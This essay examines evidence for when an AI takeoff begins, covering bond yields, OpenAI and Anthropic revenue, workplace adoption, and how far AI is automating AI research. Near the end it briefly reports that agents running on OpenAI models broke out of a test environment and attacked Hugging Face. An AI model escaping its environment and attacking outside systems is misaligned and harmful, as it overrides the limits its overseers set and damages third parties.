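With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, shares cost 33 times their dividends when growth is 2% and 9 times when it is 10%. If γ is 1, growth doesn't affect this ratio, and if γ is below 1, faster growth raises prices. (One sentence in the 2023 paper states this the wrong way round, but the example that follows it is right.) Economists disagree about which case is realistic.

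Profits can also rise without economic growth. Suppose a country produces 100, of which 10 is profit, and AI lets companies produce the same amount while spending 5 less on wages. Profits rise by half, and share prices might too. An AI company can likewise prosper by taking customers from other firms. Its share price would then reflect its own prospects rather than the economy's.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* proposes comparing companies whose products AI makes more valuable with companies it could replace. If investors took AGI seriously, the gap between the two groups' valuations should widen. In 2023 its authors thought asset prices looked normal. Even a wide gap would show only that investors expected AI to shift business between companies, which it could do without speeding up growth.

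In Andrews and Farboodi's data, neither the S&P 500 nor shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved much around the releases, apart from brief episodes early in the window. Nvidia's shares are so volatile that a modest reaction could go unnoticed. But if the releases changed investors' view of the world's future, it is odd that the clearest reaction appears in government bonds.

### Can investors be wrong about this?

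An investor who expects a takeoff sooner than others do can profit by betting against long-term bonds. By the time of the auction Tipswatch reported, the bond's yield had risen from 2.473% to 2.973% in six months, and its price had dropped by about a tenth. If the yield on a new thirty-year bond rose from 3% to 8%, its price would fall by 57%. The investor can profit before the takeoff happens, as soon as other investors change their minds.

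That gives well-informed investors a strong motive to correct prices, but they can lose money for years if other investors are slow to agree. A fund manager whose clients judge results every quarter may not be able to hold such a position for a decade. The bet is also worthless to someone who expects extinction without warning.

Market prices did not anticipate the acceleration in American productivity in the 1990s. The ten-year real yield peaked only in January 2000, about five years after the acceleration began and no earlier than official forecasters recognized it. The yield had other reasons to peak then, and TIPS were new and thinly traded. At best, the peak dates when investors were most convinced of faster growth. A jump in real yields today could show that investors had come to believe in a takeoff, but we would need other evidence to know whether they were right.

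## AI revenue, adoption and measured gains at work

Revenue measures what customers already pay AI companies, unlike share prices, which reflect what investors hope those companies will earn. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, had combined revenue running at about $130 billion a year. That is only about 0.1% of world output, but their combined quarterly revenue had grown more than fivefold in a year.

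### What the two companies earn

AI companies often quote a "run rate", which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September 2026, but its accounts imply revenue of about $35 billion over the preceding twelve months.

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that the revenue run rate had reached $81 billion by 31 October.

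OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from press reports and unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on an unnamed source. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, which relays a Guardian report, puts OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as in September.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
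| Growth from the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Growth factor over a year | almost 3 | 12 |
| Latest run rate | $50 billion, end of November | $81 billion, 31 October |
| Origin of the figures | press reports, unnamed sources | company prospectus |

Mills (2026) reported a higher figure for OpenAI in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources who said in late September that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with quarterly revenue of $10 billion. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, slightly less per month than in the second quarter. The $50 billion figure fits the quarter much better. Mills's sources may have counted signed contracts that had not yet brought in money.

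The two latest run rates add up to $131 billion, but the companies count some sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only the part it keeps from some such sales. The total therefore leaves out some of what OpenAI's customers pay.

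Including cloud and chip companies' revenue would be a bigger mistake, because it would count the same money several times. Suppose customers pay an AI developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company pays $40 for chips. The three companies have combined revenue of $200, but customers have spent only $100 on AI. Some of the cloud companies' revenue may also be money they invested in AI developers. Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic and are among its largest shareholders, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

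World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The two run rates add up to 0.11% of that. AI's full share is higher because Google and other developers also sell AI.

Combined third-quarter revenue was about 5.5 times as high as a year earlier, and Anthropic accounted for roughly 70% of the increase. But growth has slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, a pace that would multiply it by 35 over a year, and by 47% in the third, which would multiply it by 4.7. Price cuts and discounts explain a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. They reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them its third-quarter growth would have been a little over 50%. OpenAI's revenue seems to have stalled between September and November, which NDTV Profit blames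 largely on a disappointing new model.

### Revenue as evidence about the takeoff

Current AI revenue is still in the range where Christiano considers the speed of takeoff uncertain. If it grew 76-fold, to $10 trillion a year, he would consider a slow takeoff very likely because AI would already be a substantial part of the world economy.

Revenue can provide some evidence before it gets that far. Suppose that in a fast takeoff, annual AI revenue would peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives, and that the peak is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Revenue has reached $131 billion, 4.1 steps up the range, which rules out 69% of the fast-takeoff scenarios and none of the slow ones. An observer who began with even odds should now put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 76%.

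The result depends heavily on the assumed range. People who expect a fast takeoff can answer that their view implies nothing about revenue from today's AI, and that a market of billions of dollars for software that translates or writes code was always predictable. If they had expected revenue to peak between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, its growth so far would be no evidence against them. But they must expect a peak somewhere, because if AI transforms the economy before the most powerful systems exist, the takeoff is slow by definition. Revenue in the trillions would therefore be much stronger evidence of a slow takeoff than revenue in the billions.

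Very fast revenue growth can also point towards a fast takeoff. If revenue kept growing as it did over the past year, the rate would be well above the roughly threefold growth that separates slow takeoff from fast in Christiano's two-part model.

Revenue is only a rough substitute for AI output in that model. A company's internal use of its own AI produces no revenue, however valuable it is. Some revenue also comes from customers who use AI to build more AI. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers.

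### Extending the run rates

If revenue *R* grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a level *L* after

ln(*L* ÷ *R*) ÷ ln *g* years.

The table starts from $131 billion at the end of November 2026 and holds world output constant at $118 trillion. Its middle column uses $5 trillion a year, which Davidson suggested as an alternative marker for the start of an impact takeoff. However, he meant what AI adds to the economy, which can differ from what AI companies charge.

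| Growth factor per year | 1% of world output ($1.2 trillion) | $5 trillion | 10% of world output ($11.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | early 2030 | early 2032 | mid-2033 |
| 3 | late 2028 | early 2030 | start of 2031 |
| 4 | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | early 2030 |

If the world economy grew by 3% a year, the dates in the last column would move back by one to four months, but the growth factor affects them far more.

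These dates are illustrative, because the growth factor may not stay constant. If workers receive roughly half of world output, AI revenue of $11.8 trillion would equal about a fifth of what all the world's workers earn. Businesses could pay for AI by spending less on other software, in which case AI revenue would rise without a matching rise in output.

Anthropic's existing spending plans would support far less than trillions of dollars in revenue. The company has committed to spend about $452 billion by the end of 2030, mostly on computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That averages $106 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.80 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. At that ratio, the committed spending would support revenue of around $190 billion a year, a little more than twice the current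 run rate, though Anthropic can sign more contracts and may earn more from each unit of computing.

### How much people use AI at work

A small number of heavy users can account for much of AI revenue, so revenue doesn't show how widely AI has spread. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026.

Surveys of workers show wider but less intensive use of AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from February 2026, cites estimates by Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Jonathan Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found a smaller rise over about the same period, from roughly 30% to 36%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some recent work shows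 workplace adoption falling after its earlier rise, so the surveys may overstate how steadily use is growing.

Most people who use AI at work don't use it much. Bick found that only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of all working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025.

Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that executives, too, used AI lightly, for about 1.5 hours a week. Nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. That isn't surprising if their staff used AI as little as they did. Someone who works 30% faster for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week gets about 1% more done, and few firms could distinguish that from normal variation in their business. The survey is good evidence against large gains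 in most firms, but it can't rule out small ones.

Firms expected to use more AI over the next three years in every application except text generation. The gap between current and expected use was relatively large for robots and autonomous vehicles. These expectations are weak evidence of what firms will do, but they suggest that managers thought most of the change was still to come.

### From faster tasks to faster growth

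In experiments on single tasks, AI often saves people a lot of time. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by nearly 40%. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues measured gains of 12–25% among consultants doing realistic professional work. In a review, Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London and colleagues estimated average gains of 15–30% in real workplaces.

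The Economist combines gains of this size with the rise in working hours that involve AI and estimates that AI added 0.25–0.5 percentage points to American productivity growth over a year. The arithmetic is simple. The share of hours rose by 1.6 percentage points, and

1.6 × 15% = 0.24, while 1.6 × 30% = 0.48.

A 30% gain on a task therefore amounts to less than half a percentage point for the economy, mainly because AI was involved in so few additional hours.

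The Economist considers even this too generous, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. They may instead take more breaks or produce lower-quality work. Some studies have found that people work longer when they use AI, and others that colleagues have to check or correct poor AI output.

A gain on one task also shrinks when measured across a whole firm. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of her week writing code, and AI halves that time. She saves 20% of her week but spends a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's code, which leaves 15%. If she is one of ten employees and the other nine work as before, the firm saves 1.5% of its labour. Customers may not get the product any sooner if testing or a regulator's approval determines the release date.

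Larger gains usually require a firm to reorganise. The Economist gives the example of American retailers in the 1990s, which accounted for much of the country's productivity revival by using computers to change how they moved and stored goods. It sees little sign that firms have reorganised around AI in this way.

Most of these surveys describe 2025, however. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of that year and had grown ninefold by October 2026. Working hours that involve AI may have grown much more slowly, because software that carries out long tasks by itself can use a lot of computing while saving relatively few people time. Even so, an estimate of half a point for 2025 could easily be too low for 2026.

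Adoption surveys can date the start of widespread AI use to within a year or so, but not the start of faster economic growth, because the effect on growth they imply is too small to detect in national statistics. If firms reorganise around AI, the surveys may also show little change while the gains grow, since the same people could be using AI for the same number of hours with much better results.

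### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records may show an effect of AI before productivity figures do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks jobs at 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout the five years to April 2026, so that firms joining or leaving don't distort the results. In November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupations the lab could identify. The lab sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

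| Employment growth per year since November 2022 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | 2.0% | −3.8% |

At these rates, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations ended up about 18% lower after almost three and a half years than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed ones. Young software developers and customer service workers were among those affected. The total effect is small because people aged 22–25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample. If they were spread across occupations the same way as other workers, the shortfall would be about 0.5% of all jobs.

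The pattern fits AI better than it fits a general slump in hiring. The lab found that young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but it found no clear relation between their employment and how often people work on tasks with Claude. In the study behind the tracker, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that the decline remained when they accounted for interest rates and remote work or left out the technology industry. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't.

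Other studies cast doubt on AI as the cause of the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain it, perhaps because firms that let people work from home find it harder to train beginners. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. This counts against the AI explanation, although staff may use AI without encouragement.

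The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. Lee Tucker found that hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have used it much. After adjustments, some of the decline may have begun even earlier. Brynjolfsson's team reports that the pattern has grown stronger since its first study. That is easier to explain if AI is responsible, but a lasting shift to remote work could also have a growing effect.

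The lab's sample can't settle this, partly because it leaves out new firms, which may be hiring some of the young people whom older firms no longer take on. Studies of total employment have mostly found little or no relation to AI exposure, and Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found higher employment in exposed sectors up to 2024. If AI did cause the decline among young workers, the payroll data would suggest that it began to affect hiring after November 2022. The data wouldn't show when output began to grow faster, because a firm that hires fewer beginners may be producing the same amount with fewer people, or producing less.

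## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies use their own systems to develop the next ones. This feedback loop could greatly speed up research inside a few companies years before world output grows faster, so some people would date the start of a takeoff by that speedup. A company can use a new system in its own research within days, without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. Speeding up AI research also requires fewer skills than transforming an economy, since the research consists largely of writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results.

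Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the leading American labs have begun to automate large parts of their research, and that their workforces will soon consist mostly of AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. But an agent isn't equivalent to an employee, and the number of agents doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

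### Automation, speed and acceleration

People who say that AI is building AI may mean any of three things. The first is automation, the share of research work that AI does. The second is faster progress, meaning that AI improves more each year than it used to. The third is self-sustaining acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

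Suppose a lab makes its AI 50% more efficient every year. AI starts doing half of the programming, but experiments still wait for the same computers, and efficiency still grows by 50% a year. The lab has automated some of its work without speeding up. If growth rises to 80% a year and stays there, progress is faster but no longer accelerating. If growth keeps rising, to 80%, then 130%, then 200%, with the same staff and computers, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

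*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In its model, feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, for instance because researchers were very productive to begin with. A graph of AI capabilities therefore can't show by itself whether the feedback has become self-amplifying.

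### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number, which has no natural unit. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has been steady since, with OpenAI's GPT-5 scoring 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scoring 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

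METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

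Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at roughly four months. Horizons grow eightfold a year at that pace, but 17-fold if they double every 89 days. Anthropic's examples fit the faster pace better. The company says Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later, which is a doubling every 3.2 months.

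METR's measure can't show whether the trend sped up again during 2026, because METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in the spring, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

Small reductions in error can also make long horizons grow quickly. If a system has a 4% chance of ruining its work in each hour's worth of a task, its horizon is about 17 hours. Cutting that chance to 2% doubles the horizon to about 34 hours. A horizon may therefore grow by more hours each time even as the reductions in error get smaller. Companies can also lengthen horizons by training their systems on long software tasks, without improving other skills to match.

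### Why progress sped up in 2024

AI is unlikely to have caused the break in Epoch's trend. Epoch's index sped up ten months before Anthropic launched its programming agent Claude Code in February 2025. Until that launch, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 Claude's share was above 80%, yet the index was still rising at about the same rate.

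A change in training methods is a more plausible cause. OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months of the estimated break. Such models work through a problem at length before answering. More computing power and better algorithms could account for the pace since then. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 15-point rise in the index requires about a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable AI. They cite estimates that training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year, more than enough to explain a 15-point annual rise.

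The match is rough, because most of the underlying data are from before 2025. The same growth rates would also imply a rise of 15 points a year before 2024, when the index rose only about eight points a year.

AI could be contributing to research even if the trend is steady. If new ideas become harder to find, research effort has to keep growing to maintain the pace, and AI may now supply part of that growth. It can also take months for better research methods to produce a better public model.

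### What the companies report

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures automation directly. Its scale, from Epoch, runs from AL0 (work without AI) to AL5 (work AI does without human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

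IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built an index of automation in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. If Claude overrates its own independence, the error could affect the whole index.

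A sharp cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose Claude counts as leading a task once it does 75% of the work. If its contribution rises from 70% to 80% on a quarter of all tasks, the index jumps from 0% to 25%, but people's share of the total work falls by only 2.5 percentage points.

Even if the index is accurate, 26% implies a modest gain in speed. If that 26% of the work took people no time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much. To do twice as much, they would also have to finish the rest in a third less time. That is conceivable, since Claude helps with most of the remaining work too. But research also needs computing power for experiments, which wouldn't increase just because staff worked faster.

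Anthropic's other figures suggest larger gains. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

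There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

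OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as AI that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI had also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company found the work worth the computing power, but the share may still be small, since a 100-fold rise could mean going from 0.05% to 5%.

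These figures show that automation increased rapidly at both companies in 2026. They are much weaker evidence of faster progress, and they all come from the companies themselves.

### Easy gains and hard ones

How well AI does on research tests depends heavily on how much people have already improved what it is working on. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

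METR's version of this test started with code that people had already worked on for a long time. The code came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where 82 improvements had together made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, added only small gains. People working on the contest needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1% gain.

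Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot can quickly pick the low apples, but people still have to pick the high ones. A lab that starts using a new agent might therefore see a burst of improvements, then a slowdown until a more capable agent arrives. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup and METR's small gains are both compatible with this pattern.

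Open-ended research also requires judgement about what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, this copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but the 64% doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's researchers, because it covers only moments when they had gone off course.

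In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of training a strong AI model under the supervision of a weaker one without losing performance. Two researchers recovered 23% of the lost performance in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

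Anthropic argues that weak judgement needn't hold AI research back much. Breakthroughs are years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does nearly all of that work, each researcher can direct far more of it. This is a good argument that progress would speed up, but it's less convincing that progress would keep accelerating, because the choice of direction and the supply of computers would eventually limit the pace.

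### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one. In their simplest calibration,

strength of the loop = *a* × *b* × *c*.

- *a* is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that results, in the long run, from 1% more research effort.
- *b* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
- *c* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

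A strength above 1 makes the acceleration self-sustaining. Below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before, and growth slows unless staff or computing power keeps increasing.

The paper sets *a* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and *c* at 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if *b* is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

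To estimate the gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI made no clear difference to engineers' productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, and that the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported is correct. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop has a strength of about 0.6 and is not self-sustaining.

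In a loop of that strength, an initial gain of 1% would in time lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. AI could thus more than double the pace of progress without making it self-sustaining.

The 9% is probably too high. It relies on staff's own estimates. It also treats a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort, which includes experiments on expensive computers. In one estimate the paper cites, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by only 59%, or 3% per point, and the strength of the loop falls to about 0.2.

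An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent increase. If output per researcher doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising.

The threshold is also uncertain. The table shows how it changes under the paper's other estimates of algorithmic progress, and under a hypothetical case based on OpenAI's 100-fold increase.

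| Assumption | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, as in the paper | 15% |
| It grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% |
| It grows tenfold a year | 7% |
| It grows threefold, but AI labour is 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold in six months | 21% |

If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the 9% estimate is high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the 3% estimate isn't. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Labs could narrow the range by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

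### An acceleration inside the laboratory

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. AI can learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. A lab could make explosive progress in those fields while its systems remained mediocre at work that is harder to check. A takeoff would then be visible in AI research but barely noticeable in world output.

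The acceleration could also end early if AI improved only some of the steps in training, because the others would become bottlenecks. Shortages of good training data or computing power could have the same effect.

AI also speeds up its own development by earning money, which companies spend on chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already visible at individual companies. It could drive rapid progress even if AI did no research, although investors still provide much of the money that labs spend.

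### Has the acceleration started?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He was arguing for slowing AI development, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs and develops its successor without people, and says "we are not there yet".

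Both statements can be true because people use the term differently. Cunningham and Whitfill found that some writers apply it to any case where AI contributes to its own improvement, while others require complete automation or faster-than-exponential growth. Amodei's claim is well supported in the broadest sense of the term, but the evidence does not show that AI progress is already accelerating by itself.

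Forecasts also diverge because they address different questions. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, the median chance given for growth in effective compute tripling by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. Clark's forecast was about automation and the METR forecasts were about speed, so they don't contradict each other.

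Anthropic's threshold for speed is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. As of September 2026, it had not found one. The technology writer Ramez Naam was also sceptical that month. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read AI's results on real research tasks from OpenAI as flat. That is evidence against a broad improvement in research ability, though AI could still be taking over more of the easier work.

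The evidence became less clear in November, when METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. METR also found that benchmark scores were rising faster than Anthropic had reported, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. People who follow only public models would therefore notice such a change late.

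A doubling would be large enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, but only if it lasted and AI caused it. Progress can also double because a company hires more researchers or buys more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI could cause the entire doubling even if the loop were not self-sustaining. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

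## How the choice of starting point changes the answer

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". His reasons were that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways and made their users much more productive. Some scientists reported getting two or three times as much done as before. Researchers were also using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He didn't claim that daily life had changed much, and noted that robots weren't walking the streets and people still died of disease.

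Altman gave no threshold, so nobody can check his claim against a number. He also expects people to treat each new ability as routine soon after it appears, so an ordinary-looking world is not evidence against the claim. It is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

In an online discussion the same year, a sceptic argued that takeoff had not started by Christiano's rule, because world output had not doubled in four years and AI had no visible effect on it. Another commenter replied that takeoff had begun, because AI was better than most people in some areas and was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The commenter noted that people used to picture takeoff as the passage from AGI to superintelligence, but systems that weren't AGI had acquired abilities most people once thought would require it.

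The commenter and the sceptic disagreed about which event marks the start of takeoff, but hardly about the facts. Neither disputed that AI helped programmers or claimed that output was growing faster. The sceptic answered that if takeoff has begun and superintelligence is only a few years away, Christiano would call the takeoff fast, because the world has not been transformed first. Rapid progress in AI can therefore be evidence both that a takeoff has begun and that it is not slow.

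### Claims made in 2026

In February 2026, after productivity growth had doubled in 2025, a Stanford AI expert said that a productivity "liftoff" had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Other claims relied on what AI could do. Sam Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, accepted that the agents had escaped but disagreed that the singularity had arrived. In his view, the singularity would also require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. These agents were trying to complete a task people had given them, and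 OpenAI could still shut them down.

Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October that "the singularity is here". He pointed to AI's results in mathematics, physics and biology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He also presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American GDP rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Even in that scenario, the economy grows 43% in four years, or about 9.4% a year, which is less than halfway to doubling. Real growth would be lower if the $44 trillion includes inflation.

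### Starting points in AI capabilities

Davidson's capabilities takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by pay, and ends when it could readily automate 100%. If AI could readily automate tasks that take up 30% of the hours but earn only 15% of the pay, the takeoff would not have started.

Nobody publishes regular figures for this share. In 2023, Scott Alexander couldn't rule out that AI could already do 20% of jobs. Generative AI was involved in 5.7% of American working hours in mid-2025, but that figure doesn't show how much work AI could do, because AI only helped with much of that work and may be capable of other work that firms haven't given it. One careful observer could date the start to 2025 and another to 2028, and existing data would not show which was right. If the start was 2026, Davidson's central estimate of three years would put the end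 in 2029, his aggressive estimate in 2026 or 2027, and his conservative estimate in 2042.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, uses milestones inside AI companies. One of them is the automated coder, an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still direct and review the work, so nobody seems to have reached this milestone yet.

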